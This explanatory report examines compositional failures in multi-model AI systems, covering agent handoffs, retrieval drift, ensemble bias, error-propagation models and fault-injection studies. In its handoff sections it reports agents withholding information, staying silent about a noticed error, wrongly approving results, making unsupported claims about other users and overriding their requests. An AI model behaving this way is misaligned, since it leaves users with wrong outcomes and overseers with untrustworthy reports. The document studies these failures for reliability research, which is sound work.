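# Failures of composition in multi-model AI systems: cascading errors, retrieval-generation drift and aggregation bias

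## What makes a failure compositional rather than the fault of one model?

Many AI products combine several models. A planning model may divide a task among other models, a search component may supply documents to a model that writes an answer from them, or several models may answer the same question while a rule merges their answers. These arrangements are commonly called compound AI systems, which the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines by their use of multiple interacting components. A component is any part of the system that developers can test separately.

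A compositional failure comes from how a system's components interact, and tests of each component alone would miss it. The simplest case is a slow response. In the production deployment that *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes, a model could stay within its agreed response time while the agent that relied on it and other models exceeded the overall limit. Most cases are harder to see. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) derives 23 failure modes from 150 production incidents and groups them by the boundaries between components. Compositional failures can affect safety as well as quality, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that agents that are each safe in isolation do not necessarily form a safe system.

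### Three designs

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and often tools such as web search, and produces messages or actions. Agents can form a chain in which one reads a contract and lists its deadlines, the next enters them in a calendar, and a third drafts reminders. They can also form a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial analysis in which three agents covered regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, respectively, and an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work and collects results) combined their findings. A handoff is the point at which one component's output becomes another's input, and the topology is the pattern of which components receive output from which others. A cascade is the spread of one error through later components that rely on it.

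In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds documents and a generator, usually a language model, writes an answer from them. The typical fault of this design is retrieval-generation drift, a growing gap between what the user asked, what the retriever found and what the answer rests on. For example, when an employee asks how many days of leave remain after a transfer, the retriever might return the staff handbook's rules for part-time staff, and the generator might then give a number stored in its weights. "Semantic drift" is a poor name for this because linguists already use it for changes in a word's meaning over time, and information extraction researchers use it for word lists that stray from their category as an algorithm extends them.

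An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or several samples from one model, using a rule called the aggregator. For example, three models might each label a bank transfer as fraudulent or legitimate, with the majority deciding. If all three miss the same new kind of fraud, the majority label will be wrong too. In this report, aggregation bias means systematic error in a combined answer, whether from errors the sources share or from the aggregator itself. In fairness research, the same term means the harm from fitting one model to groups of people who differ in relevant ways.

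### A working test

A failure counts as compositional if each component meets its own specification on the inputs its developers tested, the assembled system still fails, and changing only the connections between components, their order or the rule for combining their outputs changes the outcome.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran an experiment very close to this last step. They split each mathematics problem into four successive calls to one model, the first of which listed the quantities and the question. In one version, each later call saw only the previous call's output. In the other, it also saw the original problem. The model, stages, prompts and output budget were the same in both. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% when later calls saw only the previous output and 55.5% when they also saw the original problem. A single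 call solved 79.5%, so even the repaired pipeline did worse than no pipeline. On a second benchmark, GSM-Hard, the researchers restored the problem with nearly every word blanked out but its layout intact. Accuracy did not recover at all, so the extra length was not what helped.

Bu and colleagues tested models with 1 to 24 billion parameters and found little sign that a better model would cope with thin inputs, which weakens the case for blaming the model. The newer gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of the problems in one call but still lost 37.0 points to the narrow connection. Tests at these sizes can't show how much the largest current models would lose.

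The way agents are connected can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computing budget constant and varied only how the agents communicated. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, mean success ranged from 0.170 for agents that did not communicate to 0.346 for a team with both an orchestrator and direct exchange between agents. A single agent reached 0.568.

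The combining rule can change the outcome even when the models and their outputs stay the same. Suppose that in the fraud example one model flags a transfer and two do not. A majority vote lets the transfer through, but a rule that sends any flagged transfer to a human reviewer stops it. The second rule would no doubt also raise more false alarms.

The test needs repeated runs because the output of these systems varies even when nothing has changed. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this run-to-run variation. If a system fails once and then succeeds once after rewiring, that is therefore only weak evidence that the failure was compositional.

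### The borderline case

Sometimes one model fails and the others pass its error along, which is a single-model failure followed by a cascade. Suppose the contract-reading agent must find 95% of deadlines but finds only 80%, and the calendar agent enters whatever it receives. Reminders go missing because the reading agent fell short of its own specification, and repairing that agent would fix the problem.

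Now suppose the reading agent finds 96%, as required, and the calendar agent would have noticed most of the missing deadlines if it had received the contract along with the list. This failure is compositional by the test, because every component meets its specification and a different connection would change the outcome.

Whether a failure is compositional or one model's fault depends on what each model was specified to do. A developer could decide after a failure that the reading agent should have had 100% accuracy, which would make the failure that agent's fault. The test is therefore useful only if the specifications were fixed beforehand. Even then, they tend to be loose. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, point out that machine-learned models lack an explicit specification of their functionality, which is partly why they rarely behave like the interchangeable modules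 of ordinary software.

Some failures cannot be clearly classified as either compositional or the fault of one model. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines an image-captioning system in which a detector listed words for what it recognised, a language model composed candidate captions from those words, and a reranker chose among them. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had proposed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. The paper concludes that nobody could separate the three components' contributions to the error.

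### What tests of the parts leave out

A model can get a case right on its own while a system built on it gets the same case wrong. *Reliability Stress Tests and Decision-Time Routing for Chest X-ray Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an X-ray on which the model CheXagent correctly reported an enlarged heart, but a multi-agent workflow built on CheXagent labelled the image "Normal". With another model, MedGemma-27B, the workflow improved the result, finding an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs where the model alone had reported nothing.

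One reason for such reversals is that a component inside a system receives inputs that other models made, and these differ from the inputs in its tests. Wu and colleagues note that the test questions for the whole system may stay the same while the inputs to a downstream model change with every update upstream. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a chip-design workflow that used different models for different stages. The stage that extracts the relevant items from a request improved, but the rate of finished designs did not, and the stage that selects components did worse than in any workflow that used a single model throughout. In several trials, the selecting model could not fit the extracting model's output into the required template.

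Errors also depend on one another. Response times mostly add up: in an example from *Atlas* (2026), a retriever that takes 12 milliseconds, a reranker that takes 38 and a generator that takes 385 give a total of about 435. Accuracy can't be added up this way, because the accuracy of each stage depends on choices made upstream. Suppose a system has ten components, each right on 90% of problems, and any single error spoils the result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) works out the case where all ten err on the same tenth of the problems, and the system is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system is right about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If no two ever err on the same problem, each spoils a different tenth and the system is never right. The components' individual test scores are the same in all three cases. For the same reason, *Reliability Engineering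 for AI Systems* (2026) rejects simply multiplying component reliabilities where components tend to fail together. In an ensemble, by contrast, overlapping errors are the harmful ones, because a vote can only correct an error that some members avoid.

Measured improvements may not add up either. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) started with a RAG system that scored 0.412 on a standard measure of search ranking. Adding together the gains from five changes, each tested alone, gave an expected score of 0.667, but the best combined system achieved only 28% of the expected gain. According to the paper, the configurations did not match exactly. The shortfall is therefore a reason to test combinations, but not a clean measure of how the changes interact.

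### When a better part makes a worse whole

Improving one component can lower the accuracy of the whole system. In a hypothetical example, a company uses two models to process 1,000 invoices. The first, the reader, extracts the total from each invoice. The second, the checker, repairs only totals that are visibly malformed, such as those with a letter among the digits. The company then replaces the reader with a more accurate one.

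| | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Totals read correctly | 900 | 940 |
| Malformed totals, all repaired by the checker | 90 | 10 |
| Plausible but wrong totals, none repaired | 10 | 50 |
| Correct totals after checking | 990 | 950 |

The reader's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but the system's falls from 99% to 95%. If *e* is the reader's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the checker repairs, the system's error rate is *e*(1 − *c*). With the old reader, this was 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The new reader lowers *e* to 0.06, but *c* drops from nine tenths to one sixth, so the system's error rate rises to 0.05. To match the old system's accuracy, the checker would have to repair five sixths of the new reader's errors.

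This meets the test for a compositional failure. The new reader is better than the old one, and the checker still repairs every malformed total. Suppose the company also sends the checker the line items, so that it can compare their sum with the total, and this exposes 45 of the 50 plausible errors. Accuracy then rises to 99.5% with the same two models.

Engineers described the pattern well before language-model agents existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) drew on experience at Google to state the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", meaning that no input in a learned system is really independent of the others. The paper also describes correction cascades, in which a team adapts a model to a slightly different problem by training a small second model to correct it, and others may then add further corrections on top. Each layer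 depends on the particular behaviour of the layer below, so a more accurate model at the bottom can make the system worse, leaving the team in what the paper calls an "improvement deadlock". The paper identifies the same danger in ensembles, where a member can become more accurate while its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

In Nushi and colleagues' captioning system, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When the researchers removed the wrong words from the list, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead.

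The downstream component can also be a person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, considered people who had learned from experience when to trust an AI's advice. An updated model can be more accurate overall and still err on cases where its users have come to rely on it. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training did not produce updates compatible with that experience. They addressed this by retraining with a penalty on errors that the old model did not make. That penalty would also have applied to the new invoice reader, at least where it misread totals that the old one had read correctly.

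Wu and colleagues showed that retraining the downstream model does not always solve the problem. They define a self-defeating improvement as a replacement model that does better on its own test while some downstream model does worse, even after the downstream model is retrained on the new outputs. In their driving system, one model estimated depth from a pair of camera images and others detected cars and pedestrians. A new depth model cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the average precision of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the new model was worse at long range, where most of the cars were, and better at short range.

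The same detector design also became less precise on pedestrians, falling from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test covered only those within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. The cause was the training data, which included distant pedestrians whose outlines had become noisier. When the training data included only nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20, so whether it helped or hurt depended on how the detector was trained.

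Recent systems built on language models show similar reversals, though the evidence is less controlled. In *AstaBench*, a benchmark for research agents, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) put the newer model gpt-5 into existing agents. A general-purpose agent improved, but most of the specialised agents did worse than with earlier models. *MuninAI* (2026), a framework for research groups, cites this result as a warning about pipelines tuned to one model. Its developers had to change the surrounding code when they added gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy rose from 0.467 on the first pass to a final 0.563.

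In RAG, improving the retrieval step can make the final answers worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested the effect of raising the number of retrieved passages from two to five. The share of questions for which the search found the right source rose from 0.726 to 0.834, but the final answers' score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.510 to 0.426. However, the generator was small and five passages nearly filled its 512-token input, so some of the loss may be specific to that set-up.

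Kim and colleagues also found that a team of agents can do better with a weaker orchestrator, but only in one of three model families. On a web-research benchmark, Anthropic models scored 0.42 when a weaker model orchestrated strong workers and 0.32 when the strong model filled every role. With OpenAI's and Google's models, the weaker orchestrator lowered the score.

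## What is lost or misread when one agent hands work to another?

An agent that takes over work usually sees little more than the sender's message. The sender may have read forty pages and been unsure which of two ways to interpret a clause, but unless the system also passes on the documents, the receiver has only what the sender wrote.

### Missing context

Suppose the reading agent sends the calendar agent the line "Notice of termination: 30 June". The contract requires the notice to reach the landlord by that date, so a reminder on 30 June comes too late to post a letter. The reading agent listed the right date and the calendar agent entered it correctly, but the line omitted that the notice had to arrive by then, which nobody had told the reading agent to include.

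Subagents can misread or duplicate work when their instructions are too brief, as Anthropic found in a product that answers research questions. A lead agent divides the user's question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In this design, the subagents cannot coordinate with one another, and the lead agent cannot redirect them while they work. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

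Longer instructions helped, but more messages do not always. Anthropic also found that its early agents distracted each other with excessive updates.

### Lost doubt and provenance

Now suppose the contract is a poor scan, and the reading agent reads a smudged date as 3 March when it could be 8 March. It writes "Deadline: 3 March". This message omits both the uncertainty and the provenance, the record of where a claim came from. The calendar agent therefore can't distinguish the guess from a date in clear print, and has no reason to request a second look.

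*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which a chain of agents estimated a probability. The later stages committed to a confident figure without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. This is one case study, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

Anthropic's research product recovers some provenance at the end. After the lead agent has gathered the findings, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the source documents to find the passage behind each claim. This shows readers where a claim came from, but it would not recover a subagent's low confidence in the passage. Human testers noticed that the product's early agents consistently chose content farms, which write pages to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs.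 Anthropic added advice on source quality to the agents' prompts, which helped. Such advice takes effect before the handoff, while the searching agent still has access to the page.

### Different units, formats or goals

The reading agent might write "04/07" for 4 July, and the calendar agent might enter 7 April. The agents' goals can also differ. If the reading agent lists both parties' deadlines and the reminder agent treats them all as the client's, the client will get reminders of the landlord's deadlines. Each agent is internally consistent and could pass its own tests.

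Strict formats prevent some of this. A fixed date format, for example, would settle whether "04/07" means April 7 or July 4, but not whose deadline it is. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents worked together efficiently when they could treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggled when they had to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

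Sometimes an agent notices a mismatch and does nothing about it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a supervising agent that told a second agent to log in to a phone service with an email address as the username. The second agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor or correct the username. The supervisor did not ask what the login required either, and the login failed.

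### Obeying an instruction that deserves a question

The agent in that example followed an instruction it had good reason to doubt. A model better at following instructions might therefore do worse when the instructions are bad. The evidence for this comes from *MAS-FIRE* (2026), whose design and results Meiklejohn (2026) summarises in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*.

*MAS-FIRE* used fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults to measure how well a system copes. It defined 15 types of fault. Eight, such as memory loss, affect a single agent, and seven, such as an ambiguous role, affect the relations between agents. It introduced these faults by changing an agent's prompt, rewriting its response or altering the routing of messages. It tested three multi-agent systems (MetaGPT, Table-Critic and CAMEL) running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

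In one of the faults, "Blind Trust", an agent is told to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. In Meiklejohn's summary, the robustness score under this fault was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, although GPT-5 is the stronger model on most benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly, including bad ones. That is plausible, but this comparison cannot establish it because the two models differ in many other ways.

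The fault was also an instruction to trust, and GPT-5 followed it, so the result is better evidence of the damage a careless rule can do than of how readily a model trusts other agents unprompted. An agent that follows such a rule meets its specification. By the test given earlier, the failure is then compositional if a different connection, such as a check between the two agents, would have prevented it.

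*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, reports that making agents more sceptical suppressed correct objections, while openness left them easier to manipulate.

A bad message usually does harm once it arrives. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injected 15,882 communication faults into multi-agent systems. Of these, 89.4% affected the wider system and 80.2% ended in task failure. The right protection depended on the fault. When an action failed to execute, handling the error at that point or having an alternative route helped. When information was corrupted or incomplete, its meaning had to be checked, and in some cases the receiver had to obtain the information again independently, as the calendar agent would by opening the contract.

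### How often these faults occur

Injecting faults measures how much harm a bad message does, but not how often agents send one. Cemri and colleagues studied failures that arose on their own and sorted them into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The NeurIPS version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* draws on more than 1,600 traces, which are records of the messages, tool calls and outputs in a single run. The traces come from seven frameworks for running agent teams, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents take roles in a software company. According to Meiklejohn, failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%.

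The researchers built the taxonomy by closely reading 150 traces with expert annotators, who labelled the same traces independently and refined the definitions to settle disagreements. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model then labelled more traces than people could manage. It matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is more informative because most failure modes are absent from most traces, which makes it easy to agree that a mode is absent.

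The shares below are of all failures found, and one run can contain several. MAST does not separate compositional failures from ordinary ones, so the last column applies the test from the previous section. "Ordinary" in that column means a fault in one model or its specification.

| MAST group | Failure mode | What happens | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% | Ordinary |
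| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% | Ordinary |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Ordinary |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and an agent reverts to an earlier state | 2.8% | Depends |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Ordinary |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | An agent restarts the exchange without cause | 2.2% | Depends |
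| | Failing to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% | Compositional |
| | Task derailment | An agent drifts away from its task | 7.4% | Ordinary |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% | Compositional |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it has received | 1.9% | Compositional |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Ordinary |
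| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% | Depends |
| | No or incomplete verification | No agent checks the result properly | 8.2% | Depends |
| | Incorrect verification | A checking agent approves a wrong result | 9.1% | Ordinary |

On this reading, just under 10% of failures fall under clearly compositional modes, about 71% under ordinary ones, and about 19% under modes that depend on the case. In the compositional modes, one agent lacks or overlooks information that another agent or the user has, and a better connection could supply it or force the agent to consider it. Even in these modes, an agent told to ask whenever a task is unclear is itself at fault if it does not ask.

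The undecided cases depend on similar details. Missing verification is a flaw in the system's design if no agent was assigned to check the result, but it is an individual agent's fault if that agent was assigned the check and skipped it. Lost history might mean that the framework cut off old messages, or that the model failed to use messages it still had.

MAST's group names can therefore mislead. The largest mode under inter-agent misalignment is reasoning-action mismatch, which happens inside one agent. *ToMAS* (2026) also hints that the group contains few clean handoff faults. It searched MAST traces with inter-agent labels for cases that could become test questions about a partner agent's state. MetaGPT alone supplied 217 candidate traces, but the whole pool yielded only 39 clean items. The items were chosen for a benchmark, however, so 39 is not a count of the genuine cases.

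Labels alone aren't enough to identify which failures are compositional, because that requires rerunning the system with different connections. Cemri and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding a check of the task's high-level objective, which raised task success by 15.6%. But the check added extra work as well as a new connection, so the improvement can't be attributed to the connection alone.

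The shares also reflect the kind of system that MAST covers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the traces came from agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, step repetition, loss of history and conversation resets do not arise in MAST's sense. Failing to ask for clarification becomes more serious, and new faults appear, such as agents never discovering a useful capability that another agent has.

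### Having the pieces but not the answer

A team can also fail after its members have exchanged what they know. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by dividing a problem's data equally among agents. In a simple task, each agent holds some of the numbers and must report the largest number overall. A program generates the data and the exact answer, so no judge has to assess the result.

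The benchmark has 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels. At the lowest level, one agent can collect partial results from the others. At the middle level, each agent mainly needs data from its neighbours. At the highest level, which includes sorting a list spread over the whole team, any agent may need data from any other. Liu and colleagues tested teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents with three channels (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files) and three open models. Running all 30 tasks in each of the 54 configurations gave 1,620 experiments. The success rate is the share of agents that submit the correct answer.

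DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. To separate the effect of coordination from the difficulty of the tasks, the researchers also gave a single agent all the data that a team would divide among its members. They defined the relative coordination cost as 1 − *S*ₖ/*S*₁, where *S*ₖ is the success rate of a team of *k* agents and *S*₁ that of the single agent. On the hardest tasks, two agents using GPT-OSS-120B scored 41.0% and the single agent 80.0%, a relative coordination cost of 48.8%. With 50 agents, the team scored zero and the single agent 26.7%.

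Larger teams had more data to handle, and the single agent also did worse as the data grew. Its success rate on the easiest tasks fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with a hundred agents' worth. Much of the decline in larger teams therefore comes from the larger problems, so comparing a team with a single agent on the same amount of data is a fairer measure of coordination.

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When they needed to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their data to one agent without being told to. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to integrate what they receive. As evidence, they cite a partial-correctness score, which was 88.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the easiest tasks, compared with a success rate of 62.0%. But on those tasks the score counts agents whose answers were close to correct, and an agent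 can get close without having all the data.

The researchers classified failures in about 300 runs. The most common, in 37.2% of runs, was that agents submitted an answer before they had gathered enough information. One agent answered 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 29.9% of runs, the agents failed to agree on an answer. The remaining category, at 28.6%, was the only one in which the researchers could confirm from the logs that an agent had received all the information and still computed the wrong result, such as 619 instead of 620. The categories overlap, but they suggest that agents are at least as bad at judging when they have enough information as they are at combining it.

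These were open models, and every team used copies of one model. Anthropic's 2026 experiments found a similar weakness in newer models. According to 冷眸, most groups struggled to reach the right conclusion when the key facts were split among their agents. The best accuracy was about 85%, below that of one agent with all the facts.

### Newer models and larger teams

Newer models can complete much larger joint tasks than those of 2025, but it is less clear that they make fewer mistakes when handing work to each other. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its team of research agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reported that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (units of text a model processes) as a chat. It considered most coding tasks a poorer fit for such teams, partly because agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents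 in real time".

By November 2026, Anthropic had run a team of 1,000 agents on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The team wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify the whole argument.

Anthropic's early attempts at such a proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Moving the work to a platform called Prove2Me solved the problem. The platform kept a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so any agent could see which statements were ready to work on. Meiklejohn reports a similar finding from *MAS-FIRE*, that a message pool open to all agents neutralised memory faults.

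The 1,000 agents didn't use Prove2Me, but they had a shared database where they could claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. One agent led, and Martin and colleagues told the other 999 to check with it if a task was unclear, which directly addresses one of the MAST failure modes. Martin and colleagues also gave the agents 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. No older model was run with the same database, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the better model. Lean also removes one of the main dangers of a handoff, because an agent can't pass off a guess as a proved statement, but contracts and research reports have no such checker.

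Some of the faults in MAST persist in models from the second half of 2025. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% with Kimi-K2 and 94% with GPT-OSS-120B. The rates in successful runs were 14%, 43% and 50%, respectively. Incorrect verification is usually an ordinary model fault, though, so these figures are weak evidence about handoffs.

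More direct evidence comes from teams in which each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings with simulated users, including a group food order and a shared budget. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents made unsupported claims about other people, and some overrode other users' requests.

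Changing how the agents worked together helped, but the right change depended on the setting. When agents shared a budget, designating a leader and stating priorities clearly helped. For the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed more of the failed orders than running them again did, so the improvement was not just luck on a second attempt.

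## Does an error grow, shrink or change form as it passes down a chain?

A common way to estimate a chain's reliability is to multiply the success probabilities of its steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the estimate is *p*ⁿ. By this estimate, a chain of ten steps that are each 95% reliable succeeds about 60% of the time, and a chain of a hundred such steps succeeds less than 1% of the time.

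A small change in *p* greatly changes how long a task can be before it is likely to fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. The chance of success falls to one half at about 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and at about 693 when *p* = 0.999. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

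The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors at different steps are independent, that no later step repairs an earlier error, and that any error ruins the result. The earlier example of ten components showed how much the formula's answer depends on assuming independence. The other assumptions are often false too.

### Adding repair

Suppose that each stage turns a correct input into an incorrect output with probability *i*, and repairs an incorrect input with probability *c*. If *e*ₙ is the share of chains that are wrong after *n* stages, then

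*e*ₙ = *e*ₙ₋₁(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*ₙ₋₁)*i*

The first term is the errors that the stage fails to repair, and the second is the errors it introduces. The error rate settles at *i*/(*i* + *c*), where the stage repairs as many errors as it introduces.

With *i* = 0.05 and no repair, a chain that starts out correct has an error rate of about 40% after ten stages, and the rate keeps climbing towards 100% with more stages. With *c* = 0.3, the rate after ten stages is about 14%. The limit is 0.05/0.35, or 14.3%, so more stages would raise the rate by almost nothing.

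This limit doesn't depend on the error rate of the first input. The error rate climbs towards 14.3% if the first input is always right and falls towards 14.3% if it is always wrong. The same stages can therefore raise or lower the error rate, depending on how often the first input is wrong.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recurrence for a model that revises its own answer. They ran five rounds of revision with eight models on eight datasets, repeating the question each time and passing on only the latest answer. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. Final accuracy converged to the same value when they started from different initial accuracies. In a chain of agents with different jobs, though, there is little reason to expect *i* and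 *c* to stay constant.

Enough error correction makes very long chains possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. Under the simple formula, an even chance of doing this would require an error rate below one in 1.5 million steps. The system instead sampled at least three answers for each step and chose one by vote before moving on. The puzzle suits this method because it breaks into small steps, each with a definite right move. On a different long task, Sinha and colleagues found that voting at each turn helped only slightly.

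### Do errors concentrate at a few points?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenge the assumption that every step is equally risky. They write about tokens within one text. By the usual argument, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that most tokens follow from grammar or from what the text has already established, and that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, decide whether it is right. They propose

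P(correct) ≈ (1 − *a*)ᵏ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *k* of the *n* tokens are key, *a* is the error rate of the key tokens and *b* is the much lower rate of the others. If 9 of 100 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest never fail, the text is right 91% of the time.

How quickly reliability falls with length then depends on how *k* grows. If *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*, reliability falls as a power of *n*, which is much slower than exponential decay. If *k* grows with the square root of *n*, reliability falls at a rate between those two, and if *k* stops growing, reliability stops falling.

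The evidence for this is weaker than the algebra. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stayed at 9%, the number of such tokens, *k*, would grow in proportion to the length of the text, *n*, and reliability would still fall exponentially, only more slowly. The gentler curves require *k* to grow more slowly than *n*, which is a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and both error rates on the same benchmark, and they leave the link between tokens and agents' steps to future work.

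Still, the idea is plausible for agents. In the contract example, reading the date is a key point, but wording the reminder mostly isn't. Arbuzov and colleagues also say that after an error at a key point, the later text stays consistent with the wrong choice, so the result is fluent but wrong.

### Errors that become harder to find

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed errors of this kind through a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the previous agent's text.

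Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real company filings, and altered 346 figures in the researcher's output before the analyst received it. They moved dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst derives an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer blames supply chain disruptions for the increase, and the reviewer approves the report. The error passes through four states, which they call raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible.

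GPT-4o then checked each stage's output for suspicious claims, without access to the filings. It found 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program that compared the figures with reference values found 91.9% at the first stage and 67.1% at the last. For both methods, the largest drop came at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculations.

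A better judge catches more errors but still misses some. Of the five models that judged the researcher's output, the best, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, found 87.0% of the errors. The models caught 71–98% of the wrong percentages but only 49–86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A cost figure inflated by 13% is still plausible for a large company, so a judge that can't look up the filing has little reason to suspect it. Singh and Pawar project that the best model would find 60–65% of the errors at the last stage, but they did not measure this.

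Detection may fall because an error has become harder to recognize or because a later agent dropped the figure. This experiment doesn't separate the two. In a later experiment with a different model, Singh and Pawar checked whether each altered figure was still in the text. Without any intervention, the share still present fell from 96.8% at the first stage to 60.7% at the last, so some of the fall in detection probably came from errors that had disappeared. But searching for the altered figures could miss errors derived from them, such as a wrong growth rate computed from a wrong cost, so the true survival rate may be higher.

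### Where to put the checks

The later experiment compared three versions of the chain, all running on gemini-2.5-flash: one with no checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. Each check was a program that compared figures with reference values. At a handoff, it also told the next agent which figures to correct. With handoff checks, 16.2% of the altered figures remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. With handoff checks, 68.6% of reports were free of injected errors, compared with 18.6% with no checks.

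The percentages in the paper are easy to confuse because they come from different runs and count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Run |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | Errors that neither gpt-4o nor the program found in the final report | gpt-4o-mini, no checks |
| 60.7% | Altered figures still in the final report | gemini-2.5-flash, no checks |
| 58.4% | Altered figures still in the final report | gemini-2.5-flash, one check at the end |
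| 16.2% | Altered figures still in the final report | gemini-2.5-flash, checks at all handoffs |
| 24.6%, 48.3%, 89.3% | Errors missed by the first, second and third check | gemini-2.5-flash, checks at all handoffs |
| 23.1% | Errors missed by all three checks | gemini-2.5-flash, checks at all handoffs |
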